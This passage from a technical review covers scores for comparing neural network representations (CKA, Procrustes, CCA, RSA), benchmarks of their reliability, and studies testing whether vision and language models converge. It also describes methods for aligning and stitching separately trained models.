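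CKA did not reach that threshold until 97% of the components had been removed, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). The Procrustes distance reached it with about 85% removed and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% removed and accuracy at 75%. But PWCCA was too sensitive to the random seed. It put the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

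Ding and colleagues then turned these observations into a benchmark. From each set of models, they took the representation that performed best on a task as the reference. For every other representation, they recorded its distance from the reference and the gap in performance, then computed the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that larger distances always go with larger gaps. The language results include the following.

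| What differs | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

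For the test with misleading word overlap, the researchers compared 100 copies of BERT that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed about equally on ordinary sentences. On pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The scores partly tracked these differences, even though the researchers had computed the scores from ordinary sentences alone. A score that responds to a change of seed is therefore not necessarily measuring noise, because the seed can affect a model's accuracy.

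The scores did worse in the tests in the last two rows. All three correlated weakly with accuracy on unusual sentences when both seeds varied, and also with the accuracy of 100 image classifiers on corrupted photos. A high similarity score between two models is therefore poor evidence that they will perform equally well on unfamiliar data.

Ding and colleagues explain the pattern with cases like models A and C, where two representations have the same directions but different strengths. CCA treats them as identical, however much the strengths differ. Procrustes adds up the squared differences in strength. CKA uses squared strengths, so a moderate change in a weak direction barely affects the score. Procrustes was the best score or close to it on every test where at least one score did well, and Ding and colleagues favor it for that consistency.

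### Changing CKA without changing the function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can also overreact. They copied a set of representations, moved some of the points in the copy a distance c in one direction, and worked out what happens to linear CKA between the original and the copy as c grows. If only a single point moves, the limit is

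(‖x‖² / average squared length) × √d / (n − 1)

where x is the original position of that point and d is again the effective number of dimensions. For 10,000 inputs, a point of typical length and d = 25, the limit is about 0.0005. The other 9,999 points have not moved at all.

This happens because the distant point accounts for almost all the variance in the copy, while in the original it is one point among many. Such a shift may not affect the network, because the next layer's output stays the same if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement.

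To test this in a trained network, Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and moved one class of images further from the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations dropped to nearly 0, yet a single linear classifier sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving one image among 10,000 also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much further.

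They then retrained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they raised the CKA values between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered them. They also made the grid of CKA values between layers resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, and accuracy stayed above 85%. In the network with raised CKA values, training had moved a group of images from one class away from the rest, as in their theorem, although they had not designed the training to do this.

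Training a network to manipulate CKA shows little about how often CKA misleads in ordinary use, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that these shifts may never occur in many applications. But they cite some evidence of natural cases, from 2022 work which found that a few unusual inputs had produced the high CKA values previously reported between the late layers of large networks. They advise particular care when researchers don't know or control how a model was trained, as with public pretrained models.

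Another experiment compared a normal classifier with a network that had memorized random labels and with an untrained network. The early layers had fairly high CKA values although the filters looked completely different. The images themselves probably contributed, since two photos with similar pixels tend to have similar representations in the early layers of almost any network. Researchers can reduce this effect by using regression to remove the similarity among the raw inputs from both tables before comparing them.

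### Simple properties can hide complex ones

Both sets of experiments show how much a few strong directions can influence CKA. That would matter less if models represented their most important properties most strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*.

Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks had a separate output for each property and learned to report both perfectly on new lists. They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each property explained. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives the figures as over 50% for the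 easy property and around 5% for the hard one.

The network does use the weaker signal. Adding a suitable vector to the representation flipped the network's answer about the hard property but not its answer about the easy one, unless the vector was extremely large.

Order of learning explains part of the imbalance, because networks learn simple properties first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard property before introducing the easy one, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear. The rest appears to arise because a complex property can be computed in several ways. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of two entries is 1 as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Networks that compute the property differently have different intermediate patterns, and no linear map turns one network's patterns fully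 into the other's. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard property first and also counted every pattern relevant to it.

These imbalances distort comparisons between models. In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on both properties with networks trained on only one. The networks that computed both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy property and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard properties even looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier properties of the same inputs. A low score between two models therefore does not prove that they compute different things.

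High scores can also be misleading. Suppose two models share an easy property, and each also computes one hard property unrelated to the other's. If the easy property has ten times the variance of each hard one, linear CKA between the models is 100/101, or 0.99. The Procrustes similarity is 10/11, or 0.91, and the mean canonical correlation is 0.5. Only the mean canonical correlation clearly reflects that half of what the models compute is different.

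Simple properties do not always dominate. When the researchers trained networks to report the color, texture and shape of objects, ordinary convolutional networks represented color most strongly. Residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers, represented shape most strongly, although they learned it most slowly. This bias toward shape disappeared in images with several objects. Like models A and C, two networks that both report color and shape correctly could thus represent the same properties at opposite strengths.

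Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial data, so the figures of 50% and 5% may not carry over to large medical models. Lampinen and colleagues also consider whether "bias" is the right word, since a property that takes more steps to compute really differs from one that takes fewer. Either way, anyone comparing models has the same problem, because a score for the whole space mostly describes the properties with the most variance.

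### The ReSi benchmark and current advice

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of scores so far. It covers 24 scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as scientific papers). Two of its six tests resemble those of Ding and colleagues. Both check whether models that differ only in seed differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions when their representations are less similar.

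In three more tests, researchers trained groups of models that differed in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial shortcut in the data predicted the right label, or how heavily the training examples were altered. Under a good score, two models from the same group should be more similar than two from different groups. The last test checks whether layers score as less similar the further apart they are in a network.

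The table gives some of the results, first for one image model (a residual network) and then for one language model (BERT). The columns for predictions and layers show rank correlations. The other two columns show how well a score separates the groups, where 1 is perfect separation.

| Score | Differences in predictions | Random labels | Shortcuts | Distance between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
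| PWCCA | 0.13 / −0.32 | 0.81 / 0.27 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.11 / 1.00 |
| SVCCA | 0.21 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.36 | 0.20 / 0.64 |
| Procrustes | 0.24 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| RSA | 0.12 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.47 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Linear CKA | 0.30 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.38 | 0.87 / 0.96 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.36 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.96 |

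In the image model, most scores almost perfectly separated networks by how much they relied on the shortcut. In BERT, no score in the benchmark did better than 0.64. The image result is promising for medicine, where models often learn shortcuts, but the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew which models had learned it. They also needed groups of models to compare, and the score for a single pair would not by itself have shown whether either network used the shortcut.

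No score was best for all three types of model. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation score for language, Jaccard similarity for images, and neighbor-based scores in general for graphs. Jaccard similarity's success was unexpected because few researchers had used it to compare representations.

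Small choices in preparing the data also changed the results. The benchmark includes two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether each representation is first scaled to the same overall size. At separating BERT models trained on true labels from those trained on random labels, the distance scored 0.49 with scaling and 0.86 without it. In this case, the overall size of the representations carried information that scaling, a standard preparation step, removes.

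All the ReSi comparisons between models use the last hidden layer, and the researchers could not fully control what each model learned. Two networks trained in the same way may have learned different solutions, in which case the benchmark penalizes a score that correctly rates them as different. In the tests based on predictions, a difference in predictions may also come from the final classifier rather than the representation it receives.

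Later work has not identified a best score either. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested new scores on both ReSi and the benchmark of Ding and colleagues, and describes performance as "very task-dependent". *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with a direct test of function, in which a small trained map joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. CKA sometimes differed greatly from the result of that test on images constructed so that the first network represents them in the same way as ordinary test images. The paper also notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so a CKA of 0.8 does not show what share of performance the joined network would keep.

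Davari and colleagues advise reporting several scores and stating which notion of similarity each one captures. For image models, the ReSi results support reporting a neighbor-based score alongside CKA. Procrustes is a sensible addition because it gives weaker directions more influence than CKA does and has a simple geometric meaning. If the aim is to move a classifier from one model to another, it is better still to fit the linear map and test the classifier on inputs not used in the fitting.

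## Surveys of public models: do their representations converge?

Researchers have used these scores to compare dozens of public models, mostly to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, models should become more alike as they become more capable. The surveys find agreement well above chance, but the amount of agreement, and whether it grows with capability, depend on the score and the number of inputs.

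### The original survey

Huh and colleagues started with 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They ran photographs of scenes through all of them and computed the neighbor overlap between models. They also tested each model on a benchmark of varied image tasks and grouped the models by performance. The models that solved the most tasks had the highest overlap with one another, while the weak models varied more.

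The more surprising claim is about vision and language models, which receive different kinds of input. The researchers gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. They did this for every combination of a vision layer and a language layer and kept the highest score. The largest language model was Llama-3-70B. The vision models included DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns from images with captions.

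The overlap between language and vision models rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted web text, and it was also higher for better vision models. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2 scored higher on tests of common sense and school mathematics. CLIP had the highest overlap, as expected for a model trained on captions, but the overlap fell somewhat after CLIP was trained further to classify images.

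The overlap never exceeded 0.16, so the two models shared fewer than two of an item's ten neighbors on average. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain. Some of the shortfall may come from the captions, which *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) describes as short and noisy. In a separate test, Huh and colleagues found that overlap increased when they gave the language models more detailed descriptions of the same images.

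### Width, depth and the permutation correction

The upward trend could also be an artifact, because more capable models tend to be larger and some similarity scores rise with size even when two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces this inflation to width and depth.

CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs, and the bias is worse for models with greater width, the number of values in each representation. This comparison always uses 1,024 inputs, while the models' widths range from about 190 to 8,200. For unrelated noise, linear CKA would be about 0.16 at the smallest width and 0.89 at the largest, though the bias is milder in real models. Neighbor overlap is largely unaffected because its chance level does not depend on width.

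Depth matters because researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best match. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 24 give 288 comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 1% chance of exceeding some score by luck, the best would exceed it 94% of the time. Adjacent layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect, but a deeper model still has more chances of a lucky match. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models made of pure noise, the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

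Their correction estimates what the whole procedure would report for the same two models if their inputs were unrelated:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model, and find the maximum again.
3. Repeat this with many different shuffles, for example 200.
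4. Pool the shuffled maxima with the real one and take the value 95% of the way up the ordered list as the threshold, τ.
5. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T does not exceed τ. This formula is for scores whose highest possible value is 1.

Suppose a small pair of models has a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, while a large pair has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. The corrected score is 0.20 for both, so the large models are no more alike than the small ones. The shuffling also has to cover the choice of the best layers, because deeper models still get higher scores if researchers correct each pair of layers separately and then take the maximum.

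Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the families Huh and colleagues used. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the language model's capability.

| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The researchers conclude that after the correction, the evidence for convergence in global structure largely disappears, while agreement about neighbors survives. They also computed a corrected kernel CKA with a narrow kernel, which depends on the distances between nearby points, and found no agreement. The models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how close they are. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement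 of the original hypothesis. Video models showed the same pattern if they were large enough.

The correction may remove too much, however. Shi and colleagues object that the threshold for a maximum over layers rises with the effective number of dimensions. The highest shuffled score can come from a different pair of layers than the highest real score, so the correction may penalize a model for a layer that did not contribute to its result. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's representations separately, without knowing which image went with which caption. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, the corrected trend in CKA kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

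The contrast between "local" and "global" measures is not only one of scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbor overlap depends on the identity of the neighbors, while CKA depends on distances. That study also looked for global agreement that doesn't depend on exact distances, using the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the least total length. It found that models converge on this too. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models simply join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbor result. The remaining links agree more often than chance, with no established trend in model size.

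### More images, finer distinctions

Neighbor overlap can overstate how similar two models are when the collection is small. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images, both models may pick the same vehicle as the nearest neighbor of a car because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbors in much larger collections, first a million Wikipedia images and then 15 million images from the web.

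For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbor, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. With so many candidates, the two models might match the same item with different but sensible neighbors. For example, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

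An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree in a collection of any size. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept far more of their overlap in the same large collections, so the collapse is specific to comparisons between images and text.

When the researchers instead let the number of neighbors grow with the collection, by comparing the nearest 1% of items, overlap stayed stable at every size. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original survey measured agreement about fairly broad groups. Gröger and colleagues did the same, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that survives the permutation correction is itself coarse. Shi and colleagues add a theorem that explains at least part of the drop. With a fixed number of neighbors, a larger collection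 tests agreement over shorter distances. The theorem doesn't show that the models agree at those distances.

The trend with capability is similarly fragile. It disappeared with a million images and ten neighbors, but returned when the researchers compared the nearest 1%. They also tested whether the trend extends to newer models, using 55 language models in total. They fitted a line to the models in the original survey and used it to predict the overlap between newer models and DINOv2. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. A negative R² means the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average each time. The newer models had become better at reasoning without becoming more like DINOv2. The trend partly continued, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49, when the researchers measured capability by common-sense sentence completion or text prediction. Because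 they held the vision side fixed, overlap might still rise if both kinds of model improved together, though larger versions of DINOv2 gave the same plateau.

The original test also paired each image with only one caption. Koepke and colleagues instead used datasets with 11 generated captions for each image or 12 generated images for each caption. Overlap fell as they added captions or images, partly because an image's nearest neighbor was now often another image generated from the same caption. They treat this as a flaw in the measure, and scores stayed stable when they used a version adapted for such data.

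### Missing detail or different organization?

If vision and language models disagree only because captions leave things out, longer captions should remove the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues tested this on photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, using captions of different lengths that Google's Gemini model wrote. For comparison, they measured how well two vision models agreed on the same photographs.

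Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement was 83 to 92% of the level between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58% when measured by RSA. CKA is higher because it gives most weight to the strongest directions. RSA was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions in each model and fell to 0.55 with all of them. The weaker directions contain more than noise, since language models from different families agreed almost perfectly on the order of distances within a category (0.94 to 0.98).

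Koepke and colleagues' figures only partly fit their conclusion that images and text share coarse categories but organize the details differently. Within categories, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85% of the agreement among vision models. Between categories it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, the two kinds of model agree about as well on details within a category as on the relations between categories.

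Supporters of the hypothesis give more weight to the agreement that remains. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the structure shared by vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions that people make. Both claims are consistent with low overlap in large collections, because two models can capture much of the same meaning in an image and still rank millions of near matches differently.

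*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers a different defense. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by predicting the representation of one view of an input from another view. The paper proves that training on two modalities is the same problem in different coordinates if both modalities depict the same world and their training pairs connect the same states of that world. The solutions then match up to a rotation. Most language models learn to predict the next word, which could explain why they align only partly with vision models. A text model trained as a JEPA, with 109 million parameters, aligned with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. This supports the idea that models can converge on a common representation, but not that scale is an efficient way to get there.

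### What vision models agree on

A single score does not show which properties two models share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke the representations of 162 vision models into parts that people could inspect. For each model, they used the last layer before the output to compute the similarity between every two of 22,248 photographs of objects. They approximated these similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, and two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. One dimension might pick out animals, another a color or texture.

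To find which dimensions recur, the researchers matched each model's 50 dimensions one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its counterparts in the other 161 models, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed at about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of that ceiling.

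Volunteers recruited online then looked at the photographs with the highest weights on about a thousand of the dimensions. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped objects by meaning, alone or together with appearance. Universal dimensions also predicted more accurately which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (42% correct, against 37% for model-specific dimensions and 33% for guessing) and how cells in the visual cortex of macaques would respond.

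Removing a model-specific dimension changed the similarities between a model's representations about as much as removing a universal one. So models tend to share the properties that people can recognize, but much of the structure in any given model's representations is particular to that model and hard to name.

Mahner and colleagues found little evidence that particular training choices produce universal dimensions. A model's average universality was unrelated to its size or its ImageNet accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that stronger models converge. Architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained on the same task, and neither did a larger training set. But some of these comparisons included too few models to rule out an effect. For example, contrastive models scored well above other models trained without labels, but with only ten models the difference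 was not significant.

The objective had a clear effect in one set of networks that shared an architecture and training data but learned different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth or recognizing objects. Networks trained to recognize objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation. All the networks in this set scored low compared with the full collection, probably because each had learned only one narrow task.

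### Does the training objective matter?

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images and identified the training objective as the main influence. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but they measured how consistent the similarities between models are across image sets, which is a different question. For each set, they computed the CKA between every two models, then correlated the resulting lists of similarities between sets. A high correlation means that pairs of models that are relatively alike on one set are also relatively alike on another.

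This consistency does not depend on how similar the models are. Suppose the three pairings of three models have CKA values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on everyday photographs and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on flowers. The correlation between the two sets of values is 1, although every pair is much less similar on flowers.

Across all models, the average correlation between image sets was 0.76. Relationships were most consistent among models trained without labels or captions, and least consistent between label-trained and caption-trained models. Yet the caption-trained models were the most similar to one another in absolute terms. Architecture and size mattered less than the training objective.

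The two studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Mahner and colleagues tested whether a particular dimension in one model reappears in others, mostly on a single set of object photographs, while Ciernik and colleagues tested whether the pattern of similarities between models stays the same when the images change. A training objective could strongly affect how stable that pattern is without affecting whether individual dimensions reappear. Both studies also found that architecture and size explain little.

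Ciernik and colleagues also found that strong models do not always have similar representations. On narrow image sets, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations, perhaps because models can identify objects in varied photographs in more than one way. Similarities between models on medical images, such as photographs of the retina, corresponded poorly to those on almost any other set.

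### Molecules and reasoning problems

Convergence may be easier to find where the inputs describe the same physical system. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, while others use a graph of its bonds or the positions of its atoms in space. Models trained on different datasets had very similar representations of small molecules, and models that predict the forces between atoms became more alike as they became more accurate. These results fit the hypothesis well. A shared target is plausible here because a string and a set of coordinates can specify the same molecule far more completely than a caption specifies a photograph. The close agreement among strong models was found on inputs similar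 to their training data.

Models can have similar representations of a problem without understanding it correctly. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They sorted the problems by how many of the 14 smaller models solved them. The average linear CKA between models was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, compared with 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbor overlap was also higher on the harder problems, and CKA remained higher on them after the researchers added two models with about 70 billion parameters.

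The gap varied by subject. It was clear for science questions (0.110) and misconceptions (0.084) but negligible for common sense (0.007). It reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, while other subjects allow several methods. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and acknowledge that it needs a separate test. Each group contained only about 200 problems, which is few for representations with thousands of coordinates, so the absolute CKA values are probably too high. But the groups were of similar size, so this bias is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

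Usama and Chang also compared the models with untrained copies that had random weights. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones, and their neighbor overlap was also higher. The shared text probably accounts for some of this, just as similar pixels can raise CKA between trained and untrained image networks. The permutation correction does not remove this agreement, because shuffling also breaks the link between the two models' inputs. It tests whether two models agree more than they would on unrelated inputs. To find out whether training made them agree, researchers also need an untrained comparison. Mahner and colleagues made that comparison for the vision models, and the untrained networks scored close to zero on universality.

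The language models' representations were also more similar in earlier layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A correctness probe fitted on one model was right 66% of the time on another, only slightly better than the 62.9% expected from always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions that the probe relied on changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the problems tested. These models may encode a question in similar ways but work out the answer differently.

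### Common data, recipes and ancestors

Public models often share training data or belong to the same family, so they are not independent of each other. Of the 162 vision models that Mahner and colleagues studied, 64 were trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs. Four of the 14 smaller language models in the reasoning study are versions of Qwen 2.5, three are versions of Gemma, and Nemotron-8B belongs to the LLaMA family. The 14 models form 91 pairs, but these provide much less evidence than 91 independent comparisons would.

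Public models also differ in several ways at once. In the collection that Ciernik and colleagues used, only caption-trained models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on the larger version of ImageNet learned from labels. A survey of such models cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. The link between capability and convergence has the same problem, since newer language models are usually larger and more accurate and have also been trained on more of the same web pages. Usama and Chang cite experiments from 2025 that identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similar representations.

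Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models might also converge because their developers make similar choices. Researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and they favor designs that run well on existing hardware. Even without these influences, convergence would not establish that models represent reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that different models may arrive at the same statistical description of the structure behind their data, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from that agreement.

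The results also come mostly from everyday photographs and web text. In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to align image or audio models with text models without matched pairs. They succeeded on one set of everyday photographs but failed on four other datasets, including chest X-rays and CT scans. To find out what causes agreement, researchers have to train models themselves and change one factor at a time, as Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did with their 101 medical models.

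## Aligning separately trained spaces: translation and swap experiments

An *alignment* is a rule that takes the list of numbers one model computes for an input and estimates the list another model would compute. A similarity score can show that two models' representations are similar, but it can't translate one into the other. An alignment also allows a stricter test of shared concepts, in which researchers insert the translated representation into the second model and check whether its later layers still produce the right output. This test shows whether the second model can use the information, which a probe does not show.

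### Why the spaces do not line up

Representations from different models often contain different numbers of values. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates between text models whose representations contain 512, 768 or 2,560 values. Magnitude also varies, even within one model. In Qwen3-4B, vectors in the last layer have on average about 140 times the magnitude of those at the input, according to *StateBridge* (2026), which describes a method for passing internal states between language models. The axes do not correspond either. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the difficulty as not knowing which neurons in one model match which in the other.

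Language models are also difficult to compare because each model family has its own list of tokens, the fragments into which it splits text. Gemma-2B's list has 256,000 tokens and Qwen2.5-1.5B's has about 152,000, but only about 83,500 appear on both. One model might process "Germany" as a single token and another as two, so researchers have to decide which token positions to compare.

Layers have no fixed counterparts between the two models either. If researchers keep the best-matching combination of layers, they need separate data for the final test. Most methods also need pairs, meaning representations of the same inputs from both models.

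### Linear maps and rotations

The simplest alignment is a linear map. Let X and Y hold the two models' centered representations of the same inputs, one row per input. Least squares chooses the matrix W that minimizes ‖XW − Y‖², which is

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

if XᵀX is invertible. In the earlier example of four X-rays, models A and C represent disease and chest tubes with opposite strengths. Here W halves the first coordinate, doubles the second, and reproduces model C exactly.

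Fitting W takes a lot of data because W can stretch and mix directions freely. A map between two 1,024-dimensional spaces has over a million entries, and with too few inputs it can fit even random numbers, as CCA can. Researchers therefore test it on new inputs and often use ridge regression, which penalizes large entries to limit overfitting.

The Procrustes rotation R, which underlies the score of that name, is much more restricted. We can compute it directly from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY:

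XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

Because R cannot stretch the space, it works well only if both models arrange the inputs similarly. For models A and C, the best rotation leaves A unchanged, and every image is √2 away from its target.

*Whitening* is a compromise between the two methods. *StateBridge* centers both sets of points and rescales their principal directions to have equal spread. It then finds the rotation and restores the scale and location of the target space. In the X-ray example, whitening makes the two sets of points identical. As with CCA, though, weak directions count as much as strong ones.

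A rotation can be enough to align the representations of two models that differ only in their random seed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. A dictionary fitted to one copy explained between −211% and 75% of the variance in another copy when applied directly, and 85% to 99% after a rotation. A negative figure is worse than always guessing the average. A rotation also helped between an early and a late stage of training, raising the figure from −86% to 73%. The paper did not test models with more than 10 billion parameters.

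A small alignment error does not guarantee that the second model can use the translation. *LatentPort* (2026) translates the memory that a 4-billion-parameter model builds up while reading a text and passes it to a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, which continues the text without reading the earlier part. Translations with lower error did not always lead to better continuations. The comparison also changed other parts of the method, so it does not isolate the effect of the error.

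### Stitching one model into another

Researchers can instead fit the map to whatever makes the combined model work. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this technique, called *stitching*, in 2015. It takes the early layers of a network A, the sender, and the late layers of a network B, the receiver, and puts a small map s between them. The joined network computes

B_late(s(A_early(x)))

The researchers keep the weights of A and B fixed, train only s on the task, and compare the joined network's accuracy with that of B alone. If the joined network does about as well, they count the layers as compatible.

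*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) argues that stitching is better than similarity scores for studying representations. CKA weights each direction by its variance, but in stitching a direction matters only if the receiving network's output depends on it. The stitch must be simple enough that it aligns the representations without doing the task itself. In convolutional networks, researchers often use a layer that computes weighted sums of the values at each image location separately, so it cannot combine information from different locations.

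Researchers can also fit this kind of map by least squares, without training it on the task. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches. A least-squares map is fitted to reproduce the receiver's own representation, while a task-trained stitch may produce any representation that leads to the right answer.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found evidence that a stitch can give accurate results without recreating the representations that normally reach the receiver's layer. In small residual networks, they could stitch a late layer of the sender into a much earlier layer of the receiver and still get high accuracy. If a network's layers process an image in stages, the receiver was repeating stages that the sender had already completed. The researchers suspect that their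 stitches produced different representations from the usual ones, with similar results.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the similarity of two models' kernels, the tables of similarities that CKA compares, can bound the error after stitching. This gives a reason to expect stitching to work between similar representations, but it does not prove that representations are similar whenever stitching works.

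### Describing each input by its similarity to anchors

Researchers can avoid fitting a map altogether by describing inputs in terms that do not depend on the axes. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a set of inputs as *anchors*. They replace each representation with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors:

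r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

This list has the same length in every model, and rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling the space doesn't change it. Suppose images 1 and 2 are the anchors in the X-ray example. Image 3 then becomes (−0.6, −1) in both model A and model B, which is A rotated by 90 degrees. In model C, which stretches the space unevenly, it becomes (0.6, −1). The method therefore works only if the angles between inputs are roughly the same in both models.

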